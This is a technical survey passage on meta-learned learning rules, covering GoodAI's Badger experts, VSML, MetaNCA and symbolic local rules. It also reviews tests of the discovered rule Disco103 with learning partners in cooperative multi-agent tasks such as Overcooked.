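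The outer loop discovered the procedure that turns experience into targets for the policy and the two prediction vectors. The meta-network started with random weights and at first behaved like a random update rule, and no one specified what the 1,200 numbers in those vectors should mean. It is fair to say that a machine discovered this procedure, which is the core of the algorithm, but not that it discovered reinforcement learning from scratch. The search could not have produced a rule that needed a different kind of input or agent.

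The meta-gradient limits the search further because it improves the rule through many small changes. It has no direct way to reach a better rule if every small step toward it makes the current agents worse. A language model that writes code can jump to a very different design, although the rules that Sygkounas and colleagues found this way mostly recombined known mechanisms.

The strongest evidence for DiscoRL comes from games with a fixed list of actions. It is less clear how well the rule would control a robot, whose actions, such as forces and joint angles, vary continuously. The search also improved the rule for agents learning alone. Luo and Li (2026) have since tested Disco103 with partners that are also learning, in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*.

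## One learner made of many units that share a learned rule

DiscoRL's meta-network sets targets for an agent's outputs, and backpropagation then computes how each of the agent's weights should change. Some researchers have tried to meta-learn how to compute these changes too. They build a learner from many small units that share one learned rule and exchange messages to determine what each unit should change.

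### How a Badger agent works

GoodAI, a company in Prague, published its Badger design in 2019 and named it after the honey badger, an animal its researchers admired for solving problems well outside its usual surroundings. A Badger agent consists of experts. Each expert runs the same *expert policy*, usually a neural network, but has its own memory. At each step, expert $i$ computes

$$(h_i^{\text{new}},\, m_i) = \pi_{\eta}(h_i,\, x_i,\, M_i),$$

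where $h_i$ is its memory, $x_i$ is whatever outside input reaches it, $M_i$ is the set of messages it has received, and $m_i$ is the message it sends. The meta-parameters $\eta$ carry no index $i$ because they are the same for every expert.

In the inner loop, some of the experts receive observations and feedback. The experts then exchange messages one or more times and update their memories before the agent produces its output. The policy stays fixed during this process, so whatever the agent learns about its task must be in the memories and messages. The outer loop runs such agents on many tasks, adjusts $\eta$ so that they adapt quickly, and then freezes it. This is in-context learning, as in RL², with the memory divided among identical parts.

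The experts treat feedback in the inner loop as one more input, so it does not have to be a loss, and only the outer loop needs a proper score. Rosa and colleagues list rewards, correct answers and gradients as possible forms of inner-loop feedback.

They expected this design to generalise because a single expert is too small to store the solutions to many tasks. The outer loop would therefore have to put a general method of coordination into the shared policy and leave the solutions to be stored in the memories. If every expert had its own policy, the outer loop could distribute the solutions among those policies. Suppose the shared policy has 1,000 weights and each expert's memory holds 50 numbers. Going from 10 experts to 200 increases the total memory from 500 numbers to 10,000, but the policy still has 1,000 weights.

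The learner should also be easy to enlarge, because copying an expert adds memory and computation without changing $\eta$, whereas adding units to an ordinary network adds untrained weights. Rosa and colleagues even hoped that an agent trained on optimisation and supervised learning might solve bandit or reinforcement learning problems without having seen any during training.

They estimated that the extra loops could easily multiply the computation needed for the search by 100 to 1,000, but argued that even this would be worthwhile if the finished policy sped up everyone's later training by 5%.

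### Guessing hidden numbers

Most of the 2019 experiments use a game in which the agent guesses several hidden numbers and receives a measure of its error after each guess. A learner that does this well has in effect learned an optimisation method.

In one version, three experts had to find three numbers, but only one expert received the error. When the outer loop scored only the final guess, the trained agent swung its outputs back and forth and hit the target at step 20. When it instead rewarded fast convergence, the agent moved quickly to the target and stayed there. In both cases, the two experts without feedback must have relied on messages from the third.

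Another version let the number of outputs vary. Each output had an address, and experts sent values to addresses using attention, the mechanism transformers use to select information, so adding an output only required adding an address. Rosa and colleagues trained this agent on three numbers, then on six, and finally on random choices of three to six numbers with 5 to 40 experts. They tested it on up to ten numbers. Its guesses got worse as the count rose above six, but they were still better than guessing the average of the hidden numbers every time.

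Getting that far required a curriculum. For the first 10,000 batches, the addresses changed once every 2,000 batches, and after that they were random every time. Without the first stage, training got stuck on a policy that gave every output the same value.

The team also tried to train an agent to copy its inputs to its outputs while giving it a "hot or cold" signal. The agent instead learned to use the signal to search, somewhat like triangulation, which is more general than copying. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small task. Using more experts also made training easier, and on a related task accuracy kept improving as the team added experts beyond the number used in training.

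Rosa and colleagues acknowledged that all their tasks were toys and that their largest agents had only about 100 experts. They thought the trained policies probably would not work on other tasks. The experiments show that identical units with a frozen policy can adapt by exchanging messages, but not that the same policy would work on new kinds of tasks.

### Whether a memory can hold a skill

Badger also assumes that a fixed network can perform a new skill if the right numbers are in its memory. This isn't obvious, because activations have far less room to store a skill than weights do. A layer that connects $N$ neurons to $N$ others has $N^2$ weights but only $N$ activations.

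Guttenberg (2020), in *Task Representation for Badger*, tested the assumption with a single network of 16 hidden layers. Guttenberg kept the network's weights fixed and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a code of 64 numbers that would make it perform a given control task. The experiment compared a network with random weights against one pretrained so that different codes would produce behaviour as varied as possible. The last column of the table gives the score that counts as solving the task or, for Acrobot, a leading published result. Higher scores are better in every row.

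| Task | Random network | Pretrained for variety | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 15 | 120 | 200 |
| Acrobot | -350 | -96 | -42 |
| BipedalWalker | -5 | -42 | 200 |
| LunarLander | -270 | -220 | 300 |

Pretraining helped on three tasks, but none of the codes solved any of them reliably, and the method did not scale to Atari games. On BipedalWalker, a code of three numbers did about as well as one of 64, so limited code size does not seem to have been the main problem. The choice of network had more effect. Some pretrained networks never scored above -100 on that task, while others reached about -40. Guttenberg concluded that each network had random blind spots, behaviours that no code could produce.

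The proposed remedy was to spread each skill over several small modules, since all the possible behaviours of a small network are easier to cover. The experiment did not test this remedy. It also did not meta-train the fixed network on tasks, which Badger would do, so it shows that variety alone is not enough but does not show that the Badger approach fails.

### Assigning credit through messages

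When a learner makes a mistake, each unit needs information about how it contributed. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and backpropagation solves it with messages that are easy to write down. For example, two connections in a row with weights $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, and no other processing, turn an input of 1 into an output of $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. If the target is 3, the error is $1 - 3 = -2$.

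The unit holding $w_2$ multiplies the error by the signal it received, 0.5, to get a gradient of $-1$. It also multiplies the error by its weight and sends the result, $-4$, back to the previous unit. That unit multiplies $-4$ by its input of 1, so its gradient is $-4$. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and 2.1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.89. Both units followed the same rule, using only their own memory and the messages they received. A rule shared by identical units can therefore implement backpropagation, provided messages travel in both directions.

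Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, built a learner that works this way, called Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML). They replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs have the same weights $\eta$ but different memories. The unit on the connection from input $a$ to output $b$ has memory $s_{ab}$, receives a forward message $u_a$ and a backward message $e_b$, and updates

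$$s_{ab} \leftarrow f_{\eta}(s_{ab},\, u_a,\, e_b).$$

It then contributes to the messages that leave the layer:

$$u'_b = \sum_a g_{\eta}(s_{ab}), \qquad e'_a = \sum_b k_{\eta}(s_{ab}).$$

The data enter as forward messages at one end of the network, and the errors enter as backward messages at the other. Because the formulas only add up messages, the same $\eta$ works for any number of inputs and outputs, in any order.

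Kirsch and Schmidhuber's version of VSML also has far more memory than meta-parameters, with a memory of 257,200 numbers and about 2,400 meta-parameters. They blamed the opposite ratio for overfitting. A recurrent network of the RL² kind with $N$ neurons has about $N^2$ weights but a memory of only about $N$ numbers, so its weights have plenty of room to store solutions to the training tasks.

To test whether the units could implement backpropagation, the researchers trained the LSTM to imitate it. Part of each memory had to behave like a weight and a bias, and an ordinary network trained alongside supplied the correct updates. The finished system then learned to classify images by running the LSTMs forward, without computing gradients. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it reached 90% accuracy without a hidden layer and 87% with one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures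 not seen during the imitation stage, it reached 80% and 76%. Gradient descent still did better. The lower scores with a hidden layer suggest that small errors in the imitation build up as messages pass through more units.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber then used evolution strategies to search for a rule from scratch, without imitation. Each of 1,024 candidates saw 500 digits one at a time and predicted each label before receiving the error. The resulting rule learned new digits faster than gradient descent when both processed one image at a time. It also worked on Fashion-MNIST, where an ordinary recurrent network meta-trained on the same digits failed badly. With more varied meta-training, the rule could learn to tell whether the sum of a list of random numbers was positive, a task unrelated to images.

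The rule behaved differently from gradient descent. In a test with two examples of each digit, it usually got the first wrong and the second right, with high confidence. Gradient descent learned little from so few examples, even when the researchers tried other learning rates.

The discovered rule learned faster at first, but gradient descent overtook it over a run of 12,000 examples. The rule's meta-training had covered only 500. The rule also needs a lot of computation, because each unit does far more work than the single weight it replaces. More importantly for credit assignment, the main discovered rule ran in a network with no hidden layer, where every unit receives the error directly. A convolutional version with two layers did only about as well on the same datasets, so it gives little evidence that the discovered messages carried useful credit through a deeper network. The imitation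 experiment shows that such messages are possible, but in that experiment someone had specified them in advance.

### A local rule for building networks

*Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (Barot, Berenberg and Khajehabdollahi, July 2026) also treats each weight as a unit. MetaNCA is named after *neural cellular automata*, grids of cells that all use the same learned rule to update themselves based on their neighbours. It replaces the cells with the weights of a neural network, and a weight's neighbours are the other weights attached to the same neurons. The rule network takes a weight, its small hidden memory and its neighbours as input, and then updates the weight and the memory.

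The process starts from random weights and takes ten steps, each of which updates a random 80% of the weights. The outer loop measures how well the finished network classifies images and differentiates back through all ten steps. It does this for several architectures at once so that the rule can't depend on any single layout.

On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units reached 97% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for the same network trained with Adam. After meta-training on three architectures, networks built by the rule scored at least 90% for most layouts with 30 or more units per layer, but those with very small layers often scored 40–50%. Adding two more architectures to meta-training brought many of these small networks above 90%. The two additions were the worst performer from the earlier run and one of the largest layouts tested, so much of the improvement may come from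 interpolating between the meta-training architectures rather than generalizing beyond them.

Barot and colleagues also trained a rule on two convolutional networks, one with filters 3 pixels wide and the other with filters 5 pixels wide. The rule produced good networks with filters 4 pixels wide, a width not used in training. The largest networks it produced had 2 million weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the best generated network reached 29.9% accuracy, while Adam reached 41.4% and 42.1% on the two training architectures. Accuracy fell sharply for smaller networks.

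Unlike VSML's rule, MetaNCA's receives no images, labels or errors while it builds a network. Everything it can use about digits is already in its 82,000 parameters, which the outer loop fitted to MNIST. Barot and colleagues describe it partly as compression and expect it to transfer poorly to new tasks. They found that one rule could build networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-100 if an extra input indicated which was wanted, but that rule had been trained on both. MetaNCA is good evidence that local communication can coordinate many weights across different layouts, but not that the weights can learn from new data.

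### Local rules as readable equations

The rules in Badger, VSML and MetaNCA are all neural networks, which makes them hard to interpret. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, searched for rules written as equations instead. In 1990, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier had proposed fixing the form of the rule and searching for its coefficients. The 2026 method revives this idea, but the computer now lists the possible terms.

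The terms are products of up to four quantities available near a layer, such as its input, weights and output, combined so that the result is a single number. Each layer's local loss is a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat L^{\ell} = \sum_n \alpha^{\ell}_n \hat L^{\ell}_n.$$

In the inner loop, every layer follows the gradient of its own local loss. The outer loop measures the whole network's ordinary loss after up to 500 updates and adjusts the coefficients $\alpha$. It stops any run whose weights become too large or too small, which limits exploding meta-gradients. In the main experiments, each layer could use quantities from itself and the next layer. For a three-layer network, this gives 24, 40 and 24 terms, or only 88 coefficients in total.

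The tests were very small. For classification, Perin and colleagues took the middle row of pixels from each MNIST digit and flipped its sign at random, which makes the task impossible for a linear method. They searched for rules using the digits 0 to 4, then used those rules to train new networks on 5 to 9. The table compares the learned rules' average losses with those of full backpropagation and of backpropagation that leaves the early layers at their random starting values. Lower is better, and each column has its own scale.

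| Training method | Classification | Reconstructing the input | Self-supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 0.77 | 1.27 | 5.50 |
| Discovered local rules | 0.89 | 1.90 | 17.11 |
| Backpropagation, early layers frozen | 0.97 | 3.35 | 22.47 |

The discovered rules closed about 40% of the gap between backpropagation with frozen early layers and full backpropagation on classification, 70% on reconstruction and 32% on self-supervised learning, where the network learns to match altered versions of the same image. The early layers must therefore have learned something useful. The classification rules reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for full backpropagation and 63% with the first layer frozen. A much older technique, which sets the first layer to the main directions of variation in the data, reached 68%.

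The largest terms of the rule for the last layer are easy to read:

$$\hat L^{3} \approx -0.025\,(W_3\, y_2)_c - 0.0188\,(y_3)_c.$$

The subscript $c$ picks out the entry for the correct class, $W_3$ is the layer's weight matrix, and $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the outputs of the second and third layers. Both terms reward a high score for the correct class, and the $y_3$ term is the ordinary classification loss. The first layer is too far away to use the correct class. Its rule instead uses the second layer's weights and output, so it can adjust to what the second layer has learned. Perin and colleagues suggest that this partly replaces backpropagation's error messages.

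They also varied how much of the network each layer's rule could use. On classification, rules that used the next layer clearly beat rules confined to a single layer, consistent with earlier theoretical work on the need for a backward channel in supervised learning. On reconstruction, the single-layer rules were competitive. Surprisingly, rules that could use the whole network did worse than those that could use nothing beyond the next layer. With the whole network available, every layer had the classification loss among its terms, and using that term alone would have amounted to backpropagation. The search failed to find this solution, much as TRPO failed to find a good bandit algorithm that RL² could represent.

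These rules differ between layers, so they are less uniform than VSML's. Layer sizes do not appear in the equations, but when Perin and colleagues doubled the width of the first layer, performance fell and training became less stable.

### Why identical units are hard to train

If two experts have the same policy, memory and inputs, they will do the same thing at every step, so a hundred such experts are no more useful than one. Small differences between experts solve the problem in principle, but training may take a long time to make use of those differences.

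A loss with two interchangeable numbers shows why:

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12(a+b)^2 + \tfrac14\big(1-(a-b)^2\big)^2.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the loss, which is lowest when one of them is 0.5 and the other is $-0.5$. The gradient is zero at $a = b = 0$, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never leaves. This point is a *saddle* rather than a minimum, because the loss rises if both numbers move in the same direction and falls if they move apart.

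Suppose the two numbers start very close together, at 0.0005 and $-0.0005$, with a step size of 0.05. The gap between them grows by about 10% per step, but after 48 steps the loss has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.245. The gap passes 0.5 around step 67, and by step 100 the loss is almost zero. Someone watching only the loss would see a long flat stretch, or *plateau*, followed by a sudden drop. If the gap starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it takes only 19 steps to pass 0.5.

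The problem is harder in Badger because its experts have no parameters of their own, so the outer loop can't make them differ by training them separately. It has to find a shared policy that magnifies small differences in their memory or input.

*Trainability of Badger* (Šimánek, 2020) studies this in a simplified version of the architecture with random connections between the experts. The task is again the guessing game, and the only feedback is the mean squared error over all the hidden numbers, which makes credit assignment difficult. If the targets are 3 and 5 and the agent guesses 0 and 0, the error is 17. Changing the guesses to 1 and 0 reduces it to 14.5. Changing them instead to 1 and $-1$ raises it to 20, even though the first guess has improved. The experts therefore have to coordinate which numbers they change and when.

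Training went through several plateaus. The agent first guessed zero for everything, then a single non-zero value for all the numbers, and then learned the numbers one at a time. During a plateau the gradients were tiny and the error drifted at random. The hidden numbers are as interchangeable as the experts, since improving any one of them reduces the error equally, so training doesn't favor any of them. Šimánek compares this stepwise learning with reinforcement learning, where agents with several separable goals also tend to learn them in turn. Conflicting gradients from the different numbers may also contribute to the plateaus, and problems with many dimensions have far more saddles than minima.

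To see what changed when a plateau ended, Šimánek measured the *mutual information* between pairs of experts, which is how much can be learned about one expert's memory from the other's. In a run with 14 experts and four hidden numbers, mutual information stayed level at first, then fell as the experts became more different. Over training, the experts' outputs also became more organised as a group, according to a measure of the information shared by two or more of them. This is consistent with the experts taking on different parts of a joint task, although the measurements can't show whether the growing differences caused the improvement.

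Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Šimánek gave each expert a different weight in the agent's output, which removed the first plateau. A modified memory update that kept more of the previous state also removed it, but Šimánek could not explain why. Šimánek does not report that either change removed the later plateaus. This makes sense if the later plateaus come mainly from the interchangeable numbers in the task, which remain interchangeable even when the experts differ.

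Each added expert contributed less new information than the last, and beyond some number, adding more only slowed training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 finding that more experts helped, since the two implementations differed and a benefit can level off. But it weakens the hope that an agent could keep improving just by adding experts.

### Ways to make the units differ

The mildest remedy is to give each expert a random starting memory. The experts then differ, but none has a permanent role, and a new copy can be added in the same way. However, the shared policy has to work for any random draw, which may make it harder to learn. VSML's discovered rules used random starting memories. Its units also sit on different connections, so each receives a different combination of inputs and errors, which may explain why thousands of identical units did not all behave alike.

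Giving the experts different inputs can also separate them, as in the guessing game where only one expert received the error. But the agent then depends on that expert to pass the error on.

Rosa and colleagues also tried giving each expert an identifier. This makes it easy to divide up the work, but the policy can learn a fixed role for each identifier, and a newly added expert would have one that did not appear in training. Kirsch and Schmidhuber considered giving VSML's units their coordinates but saw no benefit in their experiments. MetaNCA does initialise each weight's memory with the weight's position in the network. It handles new layouts within a certain range of sizes, so position information does not rule out generalisation, but its accuracy dropped for small networks outside that range. Nobody has tested whether the position information caused this drop.

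Using fixed output weights removed Šimánek's first plateau, but this change has the clearest drawbacks. It forces the experts to be different, whereas Badger was supposed to learn how to divide the work. It also stops the experts from being interchangeable, and their interchangeability was the reason to expect that copies could be added without retraining. Šimánek recognised this trade-off and suggested working on the optimiser instead, with methods designed to escape saddle points.

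A year later, researchers were still discussing how much the units should have in common. GoodAI's *Badger Seminar Summer 2021 Summary* (2021) records a proposal to add adjustable amounts of noise to the units' activations and test how the resulting variety affects learning. It also records a proposal to let units choose among several policies, though participants expected the extra parameters to increase the risk of overfitting. Both were ideas for experiments, and the summary reports no results.

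### What became of Badger

By June 2021, Badger had become the name for several projects that shared principles. In its research roadmap, GoodAI (2021) described one branch, *Memetic Badger*, that had no outer loop. Pieces of information spread between its experts, and the pieces that spread best survive. Other branches arranged the experts on a grid, let them communicate by attention, or studied learned rules for changing connections. The attention branch scaled badly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of experts. Its settings also needed adjusting for every task.

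According to the roadmap, another branch, Koopman Badger, produced a learned optimiser that generalised better and worked over longer runs than earlier ones. It did this by giving the optimiser a mathematical summary of how the whole system was changing. Because this method relies on information about all the modules together, it provides little evidence of what experts can achieve through local messages. A further branch aimed to learn every part of backpropagation, including the forward computation. GoodAI noted that VSML already had a lot in common with Badger, and was studying VSML's limits while still developing its own minimal version.

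On its *Badger Architecture* page, GoodAI still calls Badger the unifying framework for its research and describes the main benefits as expectations. The page features a simulation with up to 100,000 simple agents, far more than the 100 or so experts of 2019, but these agents gather food and form groups rather than learn a range of tasks. The newest posts listed on the page, from November 2025 to April 2026, are about autonomous drones.

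GoodAI's experiments achieved some of the original aims on toy problems. Experts sharing a frozen policy adapted to new targets, handled a different number of outputs, and on some tasks benefited from extra copies. The published work does not show one policy that learns many kinds of task, moves from supervised to reinforcement learning, or keeps accumulating skills. VSML came closer to learning many kinds of task, since one rule learned several unrelated datasets, but all were classification tasks.

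It is also unclear how much of VSML's success depended on identical units. Kirsch and Schmidhuber thought that other ways of restricting the learning rule might generalise just as well. Kirsch extended VSML to reinforcement learning in a system called SymLA, and later obtained general learners from ordinary transformers by training them on thousands of scrambled versions of one dataset. Those transformers have no built-in division into identical learners, so a sufficiently varied meta-training distribution can produce at least some of the generalisation that Badger's architecture was meant to provide.

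## Using a rule discovered for one agent among learning partners

Disco103 comes from games whose rules and probabilities stay the same whatever the agent's policy becomes. A partner that is also learning makes the agent's environment non-stationary. Let $F_t$ be the policy of the *focal* agent, the one under study, after $t$ updates, and let $P_t$ be its partner's policy. Their joint experience $D$ depends on both policies, and both agents learn from it:

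$$F_{t+1} = U_{\eta}\big(F_t,\, D(F_t, P_t)\big), \qquad P_{t+1} = V\big(P_t,\, D(F_t, P_t)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the partner's learning rule. Each update to the focal agent changes the situations and rewards its partner encounters, and so changes the partner's next update. The updated partner then changes the focal agent's data.

A learning rule that works perfectly for one learner can fail when two agents use it together. Suppose two agents choose numbers $f$ and $p$, and both receive the reward $-\tfrac12(f+p-1)^2$, which is highest when the numbers add up to 1. For either agent, the gradient of the reward is the shortfall, $1-f-p$. If only one agent learns, each update multiplies the shortfall by $1-a$, where $a$ is the step size, so a step size of 1 solves the problem in one update. If both agents use that step size, each makes up the whole shortfall. Starting from 0 and 0, they jump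 to 1 and 1, then back to 0 and 0, and repeat this forever. With two learners, each update multiplies the shortfall by $1-2a$, so the best step size is 1/2.

An outer loop that tested step sizes only on single learners would choose 1, and its scores would not reveal the problem. DiscoRL's outer loop had the same limitation. Running it among other learners would have been harder because the agents' learning is coupled, opponents adapt, and meta-gradients explode when they pass through several learners (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). Disco103 might still cope with learning partners, because it is far more flexible than a fixed step size.

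### Partners that learn from shared or separate experience

Luo and Li tested this in over 1,800 runs. They compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed version of PPO for teams, and with the same program using the learned optimiser OPEN. Their main tests used teams of two on four tasks. In *wind flocking*, the agents hold their position and match each other's velocity in a simulated wind, and the one in front shelters the other. In *navigation*, each agent has to reach a goal. In *joint passage*, the two have to get through a gap together. In *Overcooked*, they play a cooking game.

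The first experiments applied Disco103 directly to three older multi-agent benchmarks. MAPPO had the higher average return over training in all 24 comparisons. These results don't show whether learning partners were the cause, because Disco103 might have done badly on those tasks with any partner.

Comparing a learning partner with a frozen one doesn't isolate the effect of the partner's reactions to the focal agent either, because a learning partner also improves. Luo and Li therefore let the partner learn in both of their main conditions. In the *coupled* condition, it learns from the episodes it plays with the focal agent. In the *decoupled* condition, it makes the same number of updates but learns from a separate copy of the environment, while the focal agent still trains alongside this partner. The decoupled partner keeps changing, but not in response to the focal agent. The comparison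 is imperfect because the two kinds of experience may also produce partners of different ability.

### Splitting a team's progress into parts

If a team's return rises during training, either agent may have improved, or the two may have learned habits that work only together. To tell these apart, Luo and Li saved both agents before and after training and tried all four pairings of the saved versions. Let $J_{00}$ be the average return when both agents are the untrained versions, $J_{10}$ when only the focal agent is the trained version, $J_{01}$ when only the partner is, and $J_{11}$ when both are.

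The focal agent's own gain is $J_{10}-J_{00}$, and the partner's is $J_{01}-J_{00}$. If these gains simply added up, the trained team would score $J_{10}+J_{01}-J_{00}$. Any difference between that figure and the team's actual score, $J_{11}$, is *synergy*:

$$J_{11}-J_{00} = \underbrace{(J_{10}-J_{00})}_{\text{focal gain}} + \underbrace{(J_{01}-J_{00})}_{\text{partner gain}} + \underbrace{(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})}_{\text{synergy}}.$$

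For example, suppose two agents score 1 if they choose the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Untrained agents choose at random and average 0.5. After training, both always choose left and score 1, but either one still averages 0.5 with an untrained partner. The focal gain and the partner gain are both zero, so the whole improvement of 0.5 is synergy. Always choosing left is a *convention*, an arbitrary habit that works between agents that trained together. Another team might settle on right, and an agent from one team would fail every time with an agent from the other.

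Luo and Li also used a *partner bank*, a set of ten partners that the focal agent did not train with. They measured how much the focal agent's average return with these partners changed from the start to the end of training.

In navigation, the Disco103 team gained 1.066 over about 131,000 steps, but the focal gain was -0.119. The partner gain and synergy must therefore add up to 1.185. Luo and Li don't report them separately, so it is unclear whether the partner itself improved or the two agents came to depend on each other.

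An agent that has learned to work with a competent partner may do worse beside one that moves at random, so a negative focal gain doesn't prove that the agent lost skill. The partner bank is a better test. With unfamiliar partners, the focal agent's return changed by -0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero, so it had learned nothing it could use with other partners. MAPPO did much better under the same conditions. Its team gained 1.870, and its focal agent gained about 1.01 with unfamiliar partners.

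In wind flocking, both methods produced agents that improved with strangers, but by less than their teams improved. Disco103's team gained 1.448 and its focal agent gained 0.799 with strangers, while MAPPO's team gained 1.464 and its focal agent gained 0.254. Disco103's skills appeared to transfer much better in these runs, but the order reversed in a later set of coupled runs with the same physics, where MAPPO's agents gained 0.456 with strangers and Disco103's gained 0.275.

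### Changing the strength of the wake

That later experiment varied how strongly the front agent's wake shelters the other. If the simulator normally multiplies the wind force by $f$, Luo and Li replaced this factor with

$$f_{\alpha} = 1 - \alpha(1-f),$$

and kept it between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the wake has no effect, at 1 the physics is standard, and at 1.5 the sheltering is half as strong again. The reward formula stayed the same throughout. Six wake strengths, two methods, two partner conditions and 12 repetitions made 288 runs. The table gives the team's average return over the course of training for four of the six strengths.

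| Wake strength $\alpha$ | Disco103, coupled | Disco103, decoupled | MAPPO, coupled | MAPPO, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.297 | -0.172 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | -0.337 | 0.527 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.313 | -0.437 | 0.458 | 0.453 |
| 1.5 | 0.302 | -0.490 | 0.477 | 0.521 |

Disco103 did about equally well at every wake strength when its partner learned from their shared experience. When the partner learned elsewhere, Disco103 did badly, and it did worse as the wake grew stronger. MAPPO was hardly affected by where its partner learned, and it beat Disco103 in every condition. Luo and Li calculated how much each method gained from coupling, then subtracted MAPPO's gain from Disco103's. The difference rose from 0.48 with no wake to 0.84 with the strongest, and it tended to rise with wake strength in all 12 sets of matched runs.

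They call this a scaling law of physical coupling. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from one simulated task with two agents, and the wake accounts for less than half of the difference. The difference was already 0.48 when the wake had no effect, possibly because the reward still depended on flying together.

The advantage also seems to be temporary. In runs of about a million steps, Disco103 finished at 1.207 with a coupled partner and 1.232 with a decoupled one. There were only five runs of each, but they suggest that coupling affects how quickly Disco103 learns to flock more than how well it eventually flocks.

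Longer runs also undermine Luo and Li's conclusion that the more of an algorithm is meta-learned, the more it depends on a partner that responds to it. In the shorter runs, coupling changed the final return by -0.04 for MAPPO, 0.17 for OPEN and 0.70 for Disco103. Three algorithms are little evidence for such a trend, and after a million steps OPEN had the largest benefit, at 0.24, while Disco103's had disappeared.

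The other tasks give limited support. In short navigation runs, coupling made no more difference to Disco103 than to MAPPO. In joint passage, coupling seemed to help Disco103 learn faster, but the effect could be due to chance after correcting for testing three tasks. Coupling also reduced Disco103's gain with strangers on that task, by 0.54 relative to its effect on MAPPO.

### Eight times as much training in navigation

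After 131,080 steps of navigation, Disco103's team return was 1.10 below MAPPO's. Luo and Li then extended training eightfold, to 1,048,640 steps, and Disco103's return was higher than MAPPO's. The table shows the results.

| Result after 1,048,640 steps | Disco103, coupled | Disco103, decoupled | MAPPO, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with own partner | 1.829 | 1.759 | 1.742 |
| Gain in return with strangers | 1.383 | 1.334 | 1.249 |
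| Episodes completed with own partner | 67.7% | 65.1% | 94.5% |
| Episodes completed with strangers | 46.1% | 56.3% | 95.0% |

The lead of 0.087 in team return is borderline. One statistical method puts it just above what chance would explain, and another gives a p-value of 0.053. Disco103's lead of 0.133 with strangers is better supported. The short runs clearly underestimated how well Disco103 could do.

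However, the task is complete only when both agents are at their goals at the same time, and MAPPO's teams achieved this far more often. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103's agents settled for compromises that kept the distances small without completing the task. MAPPO would be the better choice for robots that need to reach their destinations, despite its slightly lower return.

Training with a decoupled partner raised Disco103's completion rate with strangers by about ten percentage points, with an uncertainty range of one to twenty points. OPEN improved by a similar amount, from 71.8% to 82.7%, after only 131,080 steps. Luo and Li argue that a partner that can't adapt to the focal agent's peculiarities keeps the pair from developing their own habits. This explanation is plausible for completion, but Disco103's return with strangers did not rise, and MAPPO's completion rate barely changed.

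### Overcooked with unfamiliar partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study teamwork with people. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, put onions in pots, and plate and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward. Agents usually train by *self-play*, with copies of themselves or with partners that learn alongside them. Such agents did very well when paired with themselves but significantly worse with a model of human play. A study with real people found the same pattern, though it was weaker.

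Luo and Li used the Cramped Room layout and trained for about 262,000 steps. Their partner bank contained four agents trained by reinforcement learning, four trained to imitate demonstrations, and two cooks that follow a competent hand-written script. The table gives average scores for coupled training. The figures for strangers before training and for the eight strangers without a script are calculated from the published averages.

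| Situation | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| With its own partner | 18.49 | 2.81 |
| With all ten strangers, before training | 12.80 | 13.34 |
| With all ten strangers, after training | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| With the two scripted cooks, after training | 11.48 | 47.24 |
| With the other eight strangers, after training | 0.87 | 0.64 |

MAPPO scored far more than Disco103 with its own partner, but less than a third as much with strangers. Luo and Li attribute this to rigid conventions in MAPPO's teams. With strangers, MAPPO's agents and their partners spent 28.1% of the time colliding or blocking each other, compared with 12.8% for Disco103. Training had raised MAPPO's rate by 18.1 percentage points and Disco103's by only 2.6.

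Judging from the table, Disco103's advantage with strangers may largely reflect how little its agents had learned, rather than how flexible they were. The advantage comes entirely from the two scripted cooks, since MAPPO did slightly better with the other eight strangers. Both methods made agents worse with strangers than they were before training. An untrained agent scored about 64 with a scripted cook, presumably because the cook did the work and the agent seldom got in the way. Disco103's agents, which had learned little about cooking even with their own partner, kept most of that score.

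Collisions don't fully explain MAPPO's losses either. Collisions rose most with the imitation-trained partners, by 28.6 percentage points, but those pairs already scored close to zero. With the scripted cooks, collisions rose by only 8.3 percentage points, while the score fell by 52.

In decoupled training, where the partner ignores the focal agent, MAPPO's score with strangers still fell by 9.2 points, compared with 9.8 in coupled training. If the drop came from the two agents adapting to each other, decoupling should have reduced it more. This doesn't rule out conventions, but they would have had to form mostly through the focal agent adapting to its partner's habits.

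### Incompatible habits and unfamiliar situations

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions don't conflict, because the stranger creates situations that the agent did not meet in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He can work it out from whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. But Bobs trained by self-play learned only about the buttons their own Alice used, and failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of them.

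Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with one another to find out which problem Overcooked poses. They also trained a second group whose practice episodes started from situations that came up when different agents played together. Each agent in this group still practised only with itself, so the group could not develop shared conventions.

| Layout | Own partner | Strangers | Own partner, varied starts | Strangers, varied starts |
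|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
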